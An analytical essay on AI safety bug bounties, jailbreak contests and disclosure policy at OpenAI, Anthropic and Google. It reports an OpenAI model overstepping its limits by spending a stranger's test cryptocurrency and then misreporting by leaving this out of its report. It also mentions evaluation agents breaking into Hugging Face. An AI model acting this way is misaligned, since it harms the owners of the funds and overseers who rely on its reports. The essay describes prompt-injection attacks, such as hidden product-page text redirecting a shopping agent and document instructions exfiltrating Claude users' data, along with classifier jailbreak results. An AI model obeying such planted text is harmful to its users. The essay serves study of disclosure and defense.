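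OpenAI launched the Safety Bug Bounty on March 25, 2026, for issues that pose "meaningful abuse and safety risks" even if they are not security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* reports a maximum reward of $7,500 for a severe, consistently reproducible issue when the report also recommends clear mitigation steps. OpenAI keeps full discretion over whether and how much to pay.

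ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty* reports that, to qualify, a problem must also lie in the design or implementation of an active OpenAI product, and an attacker must be able to abuse it to cause material harm. OpenAI does not pay for suggestions for general product improvements.

Within these limits, OpenAI lists three groups of risks. The first concerns agents, including the Atlas browser, the coding agent Codex and the connectors that link ChatGPT to other services. The main case is third-party prompt injection, OpenAI's term for an indirect injection that makes a user's agent do something harmful or leak the user's sensitive information. OpenAI requires the attack to work at least 50 percent of the time.

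A threshold like this is understandable, because a language model can respond differently to the same input, and staff need to see an attack succeed before they can work on it. But the success rate is a poor measure of danger when an attacker can easily make many attempts. If an attacker sends a malicious email to 10,000 people whose agents read their mail, and the attack works one time in ten, it succeeds against about 1,000 of them. Under the 50 percent rule, OpenAI could reject a report of that attack but accept a report of one that works every time under conditions few users ever meet. A few trials also can't reliably show whether an attack's success rate is above or below 50 percent.

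OpenAI accepts two other kinds of report about agents. The first covers cases where an OpenAI agent performs a forbidden action on OpenAI's own website at scale. The second covers any potentially harmful action not already listed, provided the report shows "plausible and material harm".

The agent group also covers the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to outside systems such as email, databases and file storage. According to Quinn, OpenAI is looking for faults that let someone trick or bypass these connections and, for example, act under another person's account. Researchers must follow the terms of service of any third party involved, which could rule out some realistic tests because agents often connect to systems that OpenAI doesn't own.

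The second group covers OpenAI's proprietary information. OpenAI will consider reports of model output that reveals proprietary information "related to reasoning", which presumably includes the hidden reasoning that some models produce before they answer. It also accepts reports of vulnerabilities that expose other proprietary information. The harm in these cases is to the company, as in the model-theft categories at Google and Microsoft. This group is also the clearest case in which a chatbot's text can qualify for payment without an agent taking any action, although text explaining how to do something dangerous ordinarily does not qualify.

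The third group concerns account and platform integrity. Examples include bypassing controls on automated use, manipulating the signals OpenAI uses to decide whether to trust an account, and evading a suspension or ban. Such a fault may not expose anyone's data, but it can help someone banned for misuse continue. If a fault lets users reach features or data beyond their permissions, OpenAI wants it reported to the security bounty instead of the safety bounty.

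### Jailbreaks and the case-by-case clause

OpenAI still excludes jailbreaks from the Safety Bug Bounty and instead runs private campaigns for certain harms. Since July 2026, an ongoing private program has offered $50,000 for a universal jailbreak of OpenAI's biological safeguards (OpenAI, 2026). That is several times the maximum reward in its public safety program, but only researchers the company has admitted can earn it.

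The public exclusion of jailbreaks is somewhat unclear. OpenAI states without qualification that jailbreaks are out of scope. It then excludes "general content-policy bypasses without demonstrable safety or abuse impact", such as jailbreaks that only produce rude language or information that is easy to find with a search engine. A jailbreak that yields dangerous and hard-to-find instructions is out of scope under the first statement, but the second seems to leave some room for it.

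A researcher with such a finding might turn to the case-by-case clause. OpenAI may reward a flaw outside the three groups if it opens a direct path to user harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps". Dangerous instructions could fail the first condition, because the person harmed would probably be someone other than the user. They could also fail the second if the only fix is to retrain the model.

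The second condition repeats OpenAI's earlier reasoning and also uses the word "discrete". In 2023, OpenAI excluded all model safety issues because it considered them a class that could not be fixed directly. It now asks whether the particular flaw has a definite fix, so some reports of bad behavior can meet the condition. If an agent sends money without asking, for example, OpenAI can make it ask for confirmation.

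However, a serious flaw may have no simple fix. Suppose a chatbot tends to encourage users who describe stopping their medication. This can directly harm users and fits the pledge's phrase "unsafe behaviors" well. But the tendency may come from the model's training as a whole, and an outsider who can't inspect that training would struggle to recommend specific steps. The clause therefore favors flaws in the product built around a model over flaws in the model's general behavior, even when the behavioral flaws are more harmful.

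### A harmful purchase and a rude answer

Two hypothetical reports illustrate how much changed between 2023 and 2026. In the first, a user asks an agent to buy a phone charger. The seller has hidden text on the product page that tells any AI reading it to add a $900 gift card and send it to the seller's address, and the agent does so.

It is unclear whether OpenAI would have accepted the report under its 2023 rules. The fault begins with a model responding badly to text, and OpenAI excluded such problems unless they had a verifiable security impact on a covered service. The researcher could have argued that an unauthorized purchase from the user's account was such an impact. OpenAI could have replied that nobody broke into the account and that the agent used only the access its user had given it. If OpenAI's view had prevailed, the researcher could only have used the feedback form.

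This case matches almost exactly the first example in OpenAI's 2026 rules, in which an attacker's text takes over a victim's agent and causes a harmful action. The researcher would have to show that the attack works at least half the time, using only their own test accounts as victims. The report should also propose a remedy, perhaps that the agent show the user the final basket before it pays. The reward could reach $7,500, and the researcher would not need to prove that the fault is a security vulnerability.

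The answer is less certain if nobody attacked the agent and it ordered 90 chargers because it misread the request. The provision for other harmful actions might cover this, since the loss is plausible and material. But the general condition that ITPro describes requires something an attacker can abuse, and a misreading may not meet that condition. SecurityWeek reports that an OpenAI model has already spent without permission: when it lacked funds for a coding task, it used test cryptocurrency from a stranger's wallet and left this out of its report.

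In the second invented report, a user teases a chatbot until it insults him. The 2023 rules exclude getting the model to say bad things to you, and the 2026 announcement gives rude language as an example of what remains out of scope. The report earns nothing under either set of rules, so the new program changed very little for ordinary chatbot output.

### Which program a report ends up in

OpenAI's safety and security bounty teams both triage reports to the new program and may move a report from one program to the other "depending on scope and ownership". A report shouldn't be rejected just because the researcher sent it to the wrong program. The choice can still affect the reward, because the two programs have very different maximums and OpenAI does not explain in its announcement how it will set the reward for a report it moves.

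The malicious email that steals a user's files could arguably fall under either of OpenAI's programs. The safety program lists third-party injection and data theft but pays at most $7,500, less than Google and Microsoft can pay for the same attack, which they treat as a security matter. The attack is also a vulnerability in the ordinary sense, so a finder would have good reason to argue that it belongs in OpenAI's security program.

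OpenAI widened the gap on November 2, 2026, by raising the security bounty's rewards. Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) reports that the midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical faults more than quadrupled on average. A critical fault in a core product such as ChatGPT or Codex can now earn a base reward of up to $30,000. Exceptional findings can still earn up to $100,000, or about $172,000 with bonuses. OpenAI promised to apply the new ranges to reports still awaiting a reward and to pay the difference on rewards from the previous 30 days.

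Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* relays one of OpenAI's examples, a flaw that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account with a single click. The reward would rise from $6,500 to $51,577 including bonuses. The $6,500 figure matches the top of the ordinary range in the old Bugcrowd rules, which suggests that the 2025 increase had raised the maximum for exceptional findings but not the rate for more usual critical flaws. Clubic adds that a reproducible demonstration can earn a 15 percent bonus. Neither account mentions any increase for the Safety Bug Bounty.

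OpenAI has published few results from the safety program. Quinn found two rewarded reports in its first few days, with an average reward of $500, and OpenAI does not appear to have released a later total. There is also no public sign that OpenAI changed the program's scope after agents in one of its own evaluations broke into the model-hosting site Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, though it could have revised the rules without announcing it. The published rules would have been of little use in that case, since they cover active products and OpenAI was running the agents in an internal test.

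## Private bounties for defeating a model's safeguards

OpenAI's public safety bounty excludes jailbreaks, but the company offers $50,000 for one kind of jailbreak in a private program. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 in a similar program. In both, the company selects the testers, tells them which model to attack, and gives them a short list of questions about dangerous biology that the model should refuse to answer. The top reward is for a universal jailbreak, which here means one that gets the model to answer every question on the list.

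### Why the companies use a fixed list of questions

Google declined to pay for jailbreaks partly because there may be no limit to their number. Many people can find a prompt that makes a model write something forbidden, and a company that paid for each one would have to decide whether it was new and how much harm it could do. A company can avoid this by paying only for a prompt that gets the model to answer all ten questions on a fixed list. Staff can then run the prompt and read the ten answers to decide whether it qualifies, and the company can set the price in advance. Google also objected that a jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, but this objection is weaker when the jailbreak elicits help with weapons, because the people at risk are outside the conversation.

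*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), an Anthropic paper, explained why a jailbreak should have to work on nearly every question. A person without scientific training who wanted to make a weapon would need detailed help with many steps and could not tell a correct answer from a wrong one. A jailbreak that works on one question would give that person little help. In the paper's simplified model, an attacker with a 60 percent chance of getting a detailed answer at each step has about a 0.6 percent chance of getting detailed answers for all ten steps.

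That figure assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard, a simplification that Sharma and colleagues acknowledged. An attacker might also find the missing steps in a textbook or get them from another model. A jailbreak that gets answers to six questions out of ten may therefore be more useful to an attacker than the calculation implies.

Early proposals for safety bounties did not include vetting. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) described these bounties as open to the public, unlike red teams, whose members the developer chooses. In private bounties, the company chooses the testers, as it would for a red team, but pays only for results, as in other bounties.

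### OpenAI's biology bounties

The series began in July 2025 with OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), which covered only ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that acts through tools. OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got the model to answer ten biology and chemistry questions from a new chat, and $10,000 to the first team that got it to answer all ten using several prompts. It could also give smaller awards for partial success.

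OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) kept the same rewards and the same number of questions, ten, with testing from September 16. OpenAI added the condition that the prompt must not trigger its moderation, so a method that worked but was flagged would no longer earn the main prize. This is reasonable if OpenAI acts on those flags.

The next round, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), opened on April 23, 2026 with only five questions, all on biology, and without the $10,000 prize for using several prompts. A single prompt can get answers to five questions more easily than to ten of the same difficulty, but OpenAI may have chosen harder questions. The round covered GPT-5.5 only in Codex Desktop, the desktop version of OpenAI's coding agent, so its results would not directly show how well the safeguards worked in ChatGPT.

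In July 2026 OpenAI made the program permanent and doubled the reward to $50,000 for both GPT-5.5 and the newer GPT-5.6. It set July 27 as the last day for testing GPT-5.5, leaving only GPT-5.6 in scope after that. OpenAI promised to tell researchers in the program about any later change in scope, so the public may not always know which model is being tested.

Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and in the two 2025 rounds they also had to submit a 150-word plan. For each of the first three rounds, OpenAI also invited people from a list of vetted biology red-teamers. Everyone it admits signs a non-disclosure agreement, which in those three rounds covered all prompts, model answers, findings and communications, so a winner presumably could not announce the win without OpenAI's permission.

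OpenAI does not appear to have published the outcome of any round, and it did not disclose in later announcements whether anyone had won an earlier one. The higher reward doesn't show whether anyone had won. OpenAI may have raised it to attract more effort after nobody succeeded, or because somebody had succeeded and it considered the finding worth more.

### Anthropic's first classifier contest

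Anthropic started earlier and has published much more. By August 2024 it was running an invitation-only bounty for safety problems in its released models. It added rewards of up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks of safeguards it had not yet released in *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, which described the initiative as in line with the White House commitments. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) reported that no technology company then had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in chatbot output. Anthropic's existing program seems to be an exception, although it was private.

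The new safeguards were classifiers, separate AI models that check what a user types and what the main model writes, and block whatever they classify as harmful. Anthropic gave testers ten questions related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It invited 405 people from 800 applications, using its own model Claude 3 Opus to score most applicants' written answers for effort, skill and ethics. Sharma and colleagues counted 183 of the 405 as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task over about two months (90 percent confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417), based partly on their own reports of their time.

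To judge the answers, Anthropic first asked a model without safeguards each question and listed the key points its answers shared. Another model then counted how many of those points appeared in a tester's answer. An answer passed if it scored at least half the unguarded model's average. For example, if that average was ten points, a tester's answer needed at least five.

None of the 113 reports contained passing answers to all ten questions. Nine reports passed on more than six questions. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report passed on more than five questions, and the best participant passed on six across all their reports combined. Anthropic scaled the rewards by the number of questions answered, so it paid $95,000 even though nobody found a universal jailbreak. Nearly $3,000 of that was for answering surveys about hours worked. Based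 on the mean estimate of those hours, Anthropic paid roughly $20 per hour of testing.

Sharma and colleagues defined a universal jailbreak as one that works on the "vast majority" of questions in a field, but the contest required one that worked on all ten of its questions. The programmer Willison (2025) was disappointed that Anthropic had made a single universal jailbreak the goal. He thought a method that worked on only some of the questions would still have revealed concerning gaps. The nine reports that passed on more than six questions support his point, though many high-scoring answers contained the right terms without enough context for anyone to act on them. Sharma and colleagues concluded that testers had mostly exploited the grading.

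The prototype was also much stricter than a usable product could be. It would have refused about 44 percent of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Refusing that many requests can itself make a model hard to jailbreak, so the contest did not establish whether a version fit for release would resist attacks.

The contest also exposed an ordinary software fault. One report at first appeared to contain a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic found that its system had sent up to 128 more tokens (short pieces of text) after the classifier flagged the answer. Anthropic attributed this success to the software around the classifiers and did not count it, though an attacker could still have exploited the fault.

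### A public contest with the opposite result

From February 3 to 10, 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by the classifiers, using eight questions about chemical weapons. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's web page announcing the contest and its results, 339 participants had more than 300,000 chats with the system over about 3,700 hours. The same number of people passed the first question, so the participant count probably leaves out anyone who didn't.

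Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one had a universal jailbreak, another had a borderline case, and the other two did not meet its definition. It had announced prizes of $20,000 for the first universal jailbreak and $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight questions by any means. It paid the four entrants a total of $55,000.

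The public contest took a similar amount of effort to the private one, but the outcomes differed. If Anthropic had ended the public contest after five days, it could have reported that nobody had succeeded in thousands of hours. The comparison is imperfect because the topic, the questions and probably the classifiers were different. By the time of the public contest, Anthropic had developed classifiers that raised refusals on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points.

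In some ways the public contest was easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was good enough, but a real attacker would have to try the instructions out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal operation it could investigate suspicious users and fix weaknesses. The grader made occasional mistakes, and Anthropic estimated that 0.26 percent of the submissions would have received a different result if graded again.

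### Later rounds and the current program

Anthropic raised the maximum bounty to $25,000 for a round on Claude 3.7 Sonnet that ended on May 18, 2025 (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, 2025). Four days later it moved the testers to a new program for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic lists this bounty among the protections for what it calls AI Safety Level 3, a stricter standard for its more capable models. The bounty thus became part of Anthropic's case that it could release such a model safely, as well as a way to test prototypes.

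*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports results from bounty testing of four successive classifier systems. It counts a jailbreak as high-risk if it got more than five of eight questions answered in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The results therefore formally count partial successes, which Willison had found missing from the first contest's goal.

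| System | Testers' queries | High-risk jailbreaks | Jailbreaks that defeated all eight questions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate checks on the user's input and the model's answer | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One check that reads input and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| A cheap check followed by a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Final version, for everyday use | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The first system was similar in design to the 2024 prototype but refused less than 0.1 percent of ordinary traffic. Testers defeated it completely four times and reported that this took an average of 27 hours. They completely defeated the second system only once, after 100 hours. The bounty therefore found universal jailbreaks once Anthropic tested safeguards that were practical to use, and Anthropic published that finding.

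The table gives weaker evidence about the last two systems. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version and found one high-risk jailbreak. At the third system's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced one or two, so the final version's lower rate may be due to chance.

No participant in the bounty on the third system found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that worked on all eight questions. But Cunningham and colleagues disclosed in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools. When a bounty turns up no universal jailbreak, that shows only that the participants did not find one in the time they spent. Determined attackers may have more time, better tools or more at stake than a $35,000 reward.

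Anthropic changed the payments for the last two systems to encourage stronger results from testers. In the first contest, testers earned the full amount for an answer once it reached half the unguarded model's detail, so they had no financial reason to improve it further. Anthropic later added a 5 percent bonus for each answer that reached three quarters of the unguarded model's detail. It also paid more for universal jailbreaks and less for partial ones, which encourages skilled testers to seek the most dangerous result but gives them less reason to report a method that works on only a few questions.

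The current rules, Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), offer up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak, depending on how detailed and accurate the model's answers are. Anthropic accepts applications continuously and gives testers free access to a version of its latest, most advanced model, protected by the same classifiers as the public version. The program is also meant to test whether Anthropic's monitoring detects the attacks.

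Participants may reveal that the program exists and that they belong to it, but they need Anthropic's permission to disclose the questions, details of the safeguards or any jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has already fixed. Anthropic may use and publish what they submit indefinitely. Some secrecy is easy to justify, because publishing a working method for extracting weapons information is dangerous. But the agreement also lets Anthropic decide which results outsiders see, and nobody else can check its grading of the answers. Anthropic has published unfavorable results, including the footnote about outside experts. The public cannot tell whether OpenAI had any unfavorable results.

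Both companies' standing programs now focus on biology. Anthropic's 2024 announcement also mentioned cybersecurity, but the first contest did not cover it. Neither program would pay for even a well-documented report that a chatbot encourages people to stop taking their medication.

### The narrow jailbreak of Fable 5

In June 2026, a jailbreak that was not universal had greater consequences than any jailbreak the bounties are known to have found. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9 with classifiers meant to prevent its use in cyberattacks. Researchers at Amazon then got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. On June 12, after learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards.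 *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it could not verify users' nationality quickly enough. The government lifted the controls on June 30.

The security writer Schneier (2026) argued in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* that the restriction had failed within days. Anthropic classed the jailbreak as minor and said nobody had found a universal one. Both accounts can be correct, because Schneier counted any bypass as a failure, while Anthropic measured how much the bypass unlocked. Anthropic's tests found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, which supports its view that the danger was small. Still, the models had become unavailable even though no universal jailbreak was known.

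Anthropic has since begun developing a graded scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. In a draft, Anthropic proposed rating cyber jailbreaks from 0 to 4 according to four factors:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different tasks it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily someone could obtain it

A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools rates zero, regardless of the other factors. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software vulnerability. A jailbreak that had let a model discover it in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have rated as severe, but the same jailbreak would rate zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

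The scale can capture differences that a test of all ten questions cannot, but it requires more judgment. Staff would have to know what other models and tools can do at the time, and they may raise a rating if they think the formula understates the risk. Anthropic also opened a channel on HackerOne for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, though its announcements do not mention a reward.

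## Whether model misbehavior is a vulnerability

Anthropic doesn't pay for reports to its new channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, but it sets few conditions. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) says that anyone can submit a report without signing a non-disclosure agreement, publish the findings after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, and send the same jailbreak to other companies whose models it affects. Anthropic's biology bounty pays up to $35,000 but admits only selected testers and keeps their findings confidential.

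The dispute over model misbehavior involves three questions that people often treat as one: whether a behavior is a defect, whether the company should accept reports of it, and whether it should pay for them. A company can, for example, accept reports of a fault without paying for them.

### Defects, reports and payments

A behavior is a defect if the system is not supposed to do it, but people can disagree about what a system is supposed to do. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, reviewed the White House's report on the Fable 5 jailbreak after Anthropic shared it with her. She said that Anthropic was not paying her. She told The Atlantic that Fable refused to review deliberately insecure code for security issues but complied when asked to fix the same code, which she considered "the model working as intended" for cyberdefense (quoted in Willison, 2026).

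Anthropic agreed that the testers had got past a safeguard, but said the behavior fell within its "safety margin", the probably harmless requests that its classifiers block as a precaution. The US government considered the same report serious enough to impose export controls. Anthropic and the government disagreed mainly about what Fable 5 was supposed to refuse, which no bounty rule could have settled.

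Accepting a report means staff read, check and answer it. Google accepts jailbreak reports only in a weaker sense, through the feedback function in each product. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried this, they could give a response a thumbs-down and label it "Offensive/Unsafe", but they received no acknowledgement and could not track what happened next. They could also use a form for unlawful content, but Google states on the form that it does not guarantee any action. With either option, they could describe only the responses a jailbreak produced, not the method behind it.

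The main reason to pay for reports is to attract work that people would not otherwise do, or to persuade a finder to go to the company first. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note Anthropic's warning that a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on a black market if there is no legitimate, well-paid channel for reporting it. But money also attracts weak reports, which staff must sort. A company could reasonably decline to pay for reports of a fault it considers serious if useful reports would arrive anyway.

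### The case for excluding jailbreaks

Google has given the fullest public case for exclusion, and OpenAI and Anthropic rely on parts of it.

Google's best-known argument, that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session, is much weaker when the user wants to hurt somebody else. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking so that they can get help with weapons and plan attacks. They do not establish how much help the models gave, but the potential victims would be people other than the user.

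The argument also assumes that the user is the one misbehaving. A chatbot might persuade a patient to stop taking her medication even though she did not attack it or ask for bad advice. The harm is limited to her own session, but that is a poor reason to ignore a report of it.

Google and OpenAI also exclude harmful output that is already available elsewhere. Google (2023) gives the example of finding a weakness in open-source software that public tools already detect. Whether this exclusion is justified depends on the output, because a model that combines scattered public facts into a working plan could still help an attacker. Microsoft's list of malicious uses includes output that greatly reduces the effort or expertise a harmful activity requires, particularly when it "reveals or synthesizes" material that is not widely available.

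It is also unclear what should count as "elsewhere". Anthropic called the Fable 5 bypass minor partly because every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration of an attack, but five of the eight models it named were its own. The comparison is still informative, because an attacker could have used any of them. But if every developer compares its model with the others, a dangerous capability can become normal without anyone deciding to release it.

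A further objection is that model faults are hard to reproduce. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) points out that models have no distinct exploited and non-exploited states, and that their behavior may change from day to day as developers update them. One response is OpenAI's requirement that attacks on agents work at least half the time.

Testers can still measure how often an intermittent fault occurs. If a prompt produces a forbidden answer in 20 of 200 independent trials, the true rate is probably between about 6 and 15 percent. After retraining the model, the company can repeat the trials to see whether the rate has fallen. Cattell and colleagues propose that vendors keep the samples from every accepted report and rerun them periodically, because a fault that disappears in one version can return in a later one. Outsiders would struggle to do this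 alone, since they often cannot see which version of a hosted model they are using.

OpenAI's original reason for excluding model safety issues was that it could not fix them individually. Google has likewise said that fixing content issues "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this, because some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. The Fable 5 case partly supports them. In less than three weeks, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. But the new classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before, and the 99 percent figure applies only to that technique.

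Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that every system it examined could be bypassed in some way, though Computer Weekly reports that AISI also saw great progress in safeguards. Ordinary software is never free of vulnerabilities either, as Anthropic notes, but they are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks. The difference, though large, seems to be one of degree.

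The large number of jailbreaks is a stronger argument against paying for them, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave's own evidence supports it. Research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple, public techniques. At Anthropic's top rate, a hundred of these would cost $3.5 million, and many might be variations on one idea. A company can limit the cost by paying only for new techniques, as Anthropic does.

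A report can also be worth paying for when no fix is available, as Brundage and colleagues argued in 2020. If a tester in the biology bounty finds a jailbreak that Anthropic's monitoring misses, the company learns of a gap in its monitoring even if it cannot yet stop the jailbreak.

Finally, Google argues that addressing content problems requires data on many conversations, which its feedback function collects, rather than a response to each report. Cattell and colleagues partly agree. A report of one email that a spam filter missed is of very little use to the vendor, and even thousands of missed emails may only lead the vendor to add training data. But a report of an easy, repeatable way past the filter is valuable, and the vendor may have to change more than the data. They also recognize that some incidents are so serious that even one is unacceptable.

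The argument from trends therefore applies much better to ordinary errors than to jailbreak methods. A thousand thumbs-down ratings might show that a model sometimes gives dangerous answers, but a researcher can explain how to get them on demand.

Most of these arguments are reasons not to pay a fixed price for every jailbreak. They are weaker reasons for refusing to read a detailed report, since a company can read one without committing to a reward or an immediate fix. They also do little to show that a jailbreak isn't a defect. The argument about information available elsewhere comes closest, but it mostly concerns how serious the defect is.

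### Security outcomes and the wider idea of a flaw

Calling a problem a "vulnerability" also determines which rules apply to the report and which staff handle it. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), a study of AI vendors' disclosure policies, describes a disagreement about whether AI vulnerabilities are special. Some researchers think they are, because the attacks exploit rules that a model has inferred from data rather than instructions that a programmer wrote. These researchers conclude that companies need disclosure rules specifically for AI.

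On the outcome view, whether an attack violates a security property matters more than how the attack works. The three traditional properties are confidentiality (only the right people can read the data), integrity (nobody can improperly change the data or system) and availability (the system keeps working). On this view, a system has a vulnerability if an attacker can make it leak private data, whether by slipping a command into a database query or into a model's prompt.

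Microsoft's severity ratings follow this view closely. It lets a company use its existing security staff and definitions. The company cannot dismiss a data leak because a model caused it, but it does not have to treat a rude answer as a vulnerability, however ingenious the prompt.

However, the outcome view leaves out much of what goes wrong in public. Piao and colleagues linked 320 reported AI incidents to vendors in their sample and found that most public incidents concerned content safety, while vendors and academics concentrated on technical vulnerabilities. The incidents came from a database of submissions from journalists, users and researchers, so it may overrepresent newsworthy failures. Even so, a company that accepts only reports of security faults will probably exclude many problems its users encounter.

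Cattell and colleagues proposed the wider term "flaw" for this reason. They define it as unexpected model behavior outside the intent and scope of the model's design. Intent is what the system is for and how well it should perform, and scope sets its limits, including known problems that the vendor does not expect to solve soon. The vendor would publish both in an extended model card, a document that describes a model and its intended uses.

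A useful card would contain testable promises. One proposed example is a malware detector with a false positive rate of 0.001 and a false negative rate of 0.1 for any customer with over 100 endpoints, such as computers. If such a customer found that the detector had wrongly flagged 1 percent of its harmless files, ten times the promised rate, it would have good evidence of a flaw without having to show that an attacker was involved.

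Under their proposal, called coordinated flaw disclosure, a report would go through these steps:

1. The reporter submits sample inputs and outputs, and explains how they contradict the model card.
2. The vendor checks whether the samples support the claim.
3. The vendor decides whether the behavior is within scope and violates the stated intent. It may ask for more data or reject the report because the samples are statistically unsound.
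4. If the vendor rejects the report, the reporter can appeal to an independent panel.

The panel is the largest departure from ordinary practice. With ordinary software, a rejected reporter can publish the details and let others test them. With a model, the vendor may be the only one with enough data to establish whether the problem exists. The panel could examine confidential data that the vendor would not show the reporter, and settle the dispute. Cattell and colleagues expected this proposal to be controversial because the vendor would lose the sole right to decide what counts as a flaw.

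The vendor would still write the model card, though, so fewer behaviors would count as flaws if it promised less. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a vendor that says its language model has no protections and puts prompt injection out of scope. They also contrast Meta's detailed card for Llama 2 with the sparse one for Mistral, a base model meant for use inside other systems. As a partial remedy, they propose a "common use" clause. A task would come into scope if enough people used a general-purpose model for it, even if the vendor never planned for that use, but they leave open how many users would be enough.

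The definition of a flaw used so far is harder to escape in this way because it includes violations of an implied policy. A company that never promised that its chatbot wouldn't encourage suicide could hardly claim that this was acceptable behavior. But the more a definition relies on implied promises, the more the panel would have to decide what a reasonable vendor should have promised.

Such a panel had few precedents to guide it. In 2024, Cattell and colleagues listed just two CVE numbers that MITRE, which manages the CVE system, had recognized for machine learning. CERT published a note about a way to bypass Cylance's malware detector, but the bypass received no CVE number. *FLARE-AI* (2026), which presents a system for reporting flaws, repeats Cattell and colleagues' point that existing disclosure practice has little precedent for many flaws specific to machine learning.

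### The Claude data leak

In October 2025, Anthropic rejected a report of what would clearly be a vulnerability under the outcome view. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, had found that hidden instructions in a document could make Claude send a user's private data to an attacker. Claude was running code in a sandbox that could contact only a short list of approved internet addresses, but one of these belonged to Anthropic, so the attacker could receive the data through an Anthropic account.

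Rehberger reported this through HackerOne on October 25. As he recounts in Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, Anthropic closed the report an hour later as explicitly out of scope because it considered the matter a model safety issue. He objected that it was a security issue because the default network setting exposed users' private information to an attacker, and he defined security as protection from adversaries and safety as protection from accidents.

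On October 30 Rehberger added an update saying Anthropic had confirmed that such data leaks were in scope and that it should not have closed the report, which it attributed to a fault in its process. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic contacted him after he published his findings. The details of the exchange come from Rehberger, and Anthropic does not appear to have published its own account.

The mistake is understandable because the attack began when Claude obeyed text that it should only have read, which looks like a problem with the model. But the attack succeeded because the software around the model let data go to the wrong account. Rehberger proposed changing only the software, so that the sandbox would let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account. Anthropic could make that change without teaching Claude to recognize every malicious document.

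Anthropic's separate reporting channels may also have made it harder to decide where the case belonged. Its current biology bounty accepts universal jailbreaks and directs technical vulnerabilities, such as misconfigurations and common web attacks, to another program. An indirect prompt injection that steals data is neither a universal jailbreak nor obviously similar to those examples, so whoever triages the report has to look at the result of the attack.

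The case also shows a weakness in relying on a company's own documents to decide what is in scope. Anthropic had already warned users that someone could trick Claude into sending information to malicious third parties, and advised them to watch Claude and stop it if it behaved unexpectedly. If a documented risk were automatically out of scope, this warning would have justified the rejection. Rehberger thought users might reasonably assume the restricted default setting was safe. They could not learn from a general warning that the restriction had a particular hole.

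Anthropic did not quickly fix the whole problem after accepting the report. On January 14, 2026, Willison's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* described a similar attack that the security firm PromptArmor had demonstrated that month on another Anthropic product, Claude Cowork. The attack again relied on Anthropic's address being on the approved list. TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* reports that Anthropic had not fixed the flaw Rehberger described in October.

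### Four difficult cases

The Claude leak had an attacker, a victim and stolen data. The following cases each lack at least one of these.

Suppose a researcher gets a chatbot to give detailed, accurate biological weapons information that nobody could find by searching. If vulnerabilities are defined strictly by outcome, this is not one, because the researcher has not read or changed anyone's data or stopped the system from working. It is a flaw, however, if the developer claims the system refuses such requests.

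Model misbehavior can arguably be a vulnerability too. Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, a jailbreak that removed all of Fable 5's safeguards would give anyone abilities that Anthropic had reserved for a small group of trusted partners. Restricting who may use a dangerous capability is much like restricting who may open a file. The comparison is weaker if the developer intends nobody to have the information.

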